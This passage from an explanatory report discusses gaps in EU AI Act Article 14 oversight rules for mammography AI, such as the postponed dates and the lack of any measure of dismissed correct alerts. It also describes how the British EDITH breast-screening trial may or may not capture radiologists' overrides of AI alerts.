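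The requirement does not apply yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. These include medical devices, so the later date should apply to most software that reads mammograms.

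Article 14 sets no maximum rate for accepting wrong alerts and no test of whether someone is sufficiently aware of automation bias. It also mentions only over-reliance, so a service could train its readers about automation bias and give them a working override button without ever finding out that they were dismissing most of the system's correct alerts.

### What the EDITH trial will record

EDITH, a British trial of AI in breast screening, could supply some of the missing evidence. The University of Warwick, one of its sponsors, says the trial will include 660,000 women in three groups and compare experts working with AI to experts working without it. A human expert will read every mammogram, and standard human arbitration will settle the final decisions. The primary outcomes are the cancer detection and recall rates. The trial had not begun recruiting when its sponsors registered it in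 November 2025, according to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025).

The University of Warwick's (2026) information sheet for EDITH participants, dated May 2026, lists the trial's outcomes as the cancers found, the women called back, interval cancers, workload, differences between groups of women, and the views of women and staff, but does not list overrides. The researchers may still record each override. If they do, they should be able to calculate a correct-alert dismissal rate, because they plan to follow the women for four years after the screening episode closes, long enough to include most cancers found at the next three-yearly screen. If they keep only the final decision, EDITH will show whether AI changed the number of cancers found, but not how many more arbitrators could have found by accepting its alerts.
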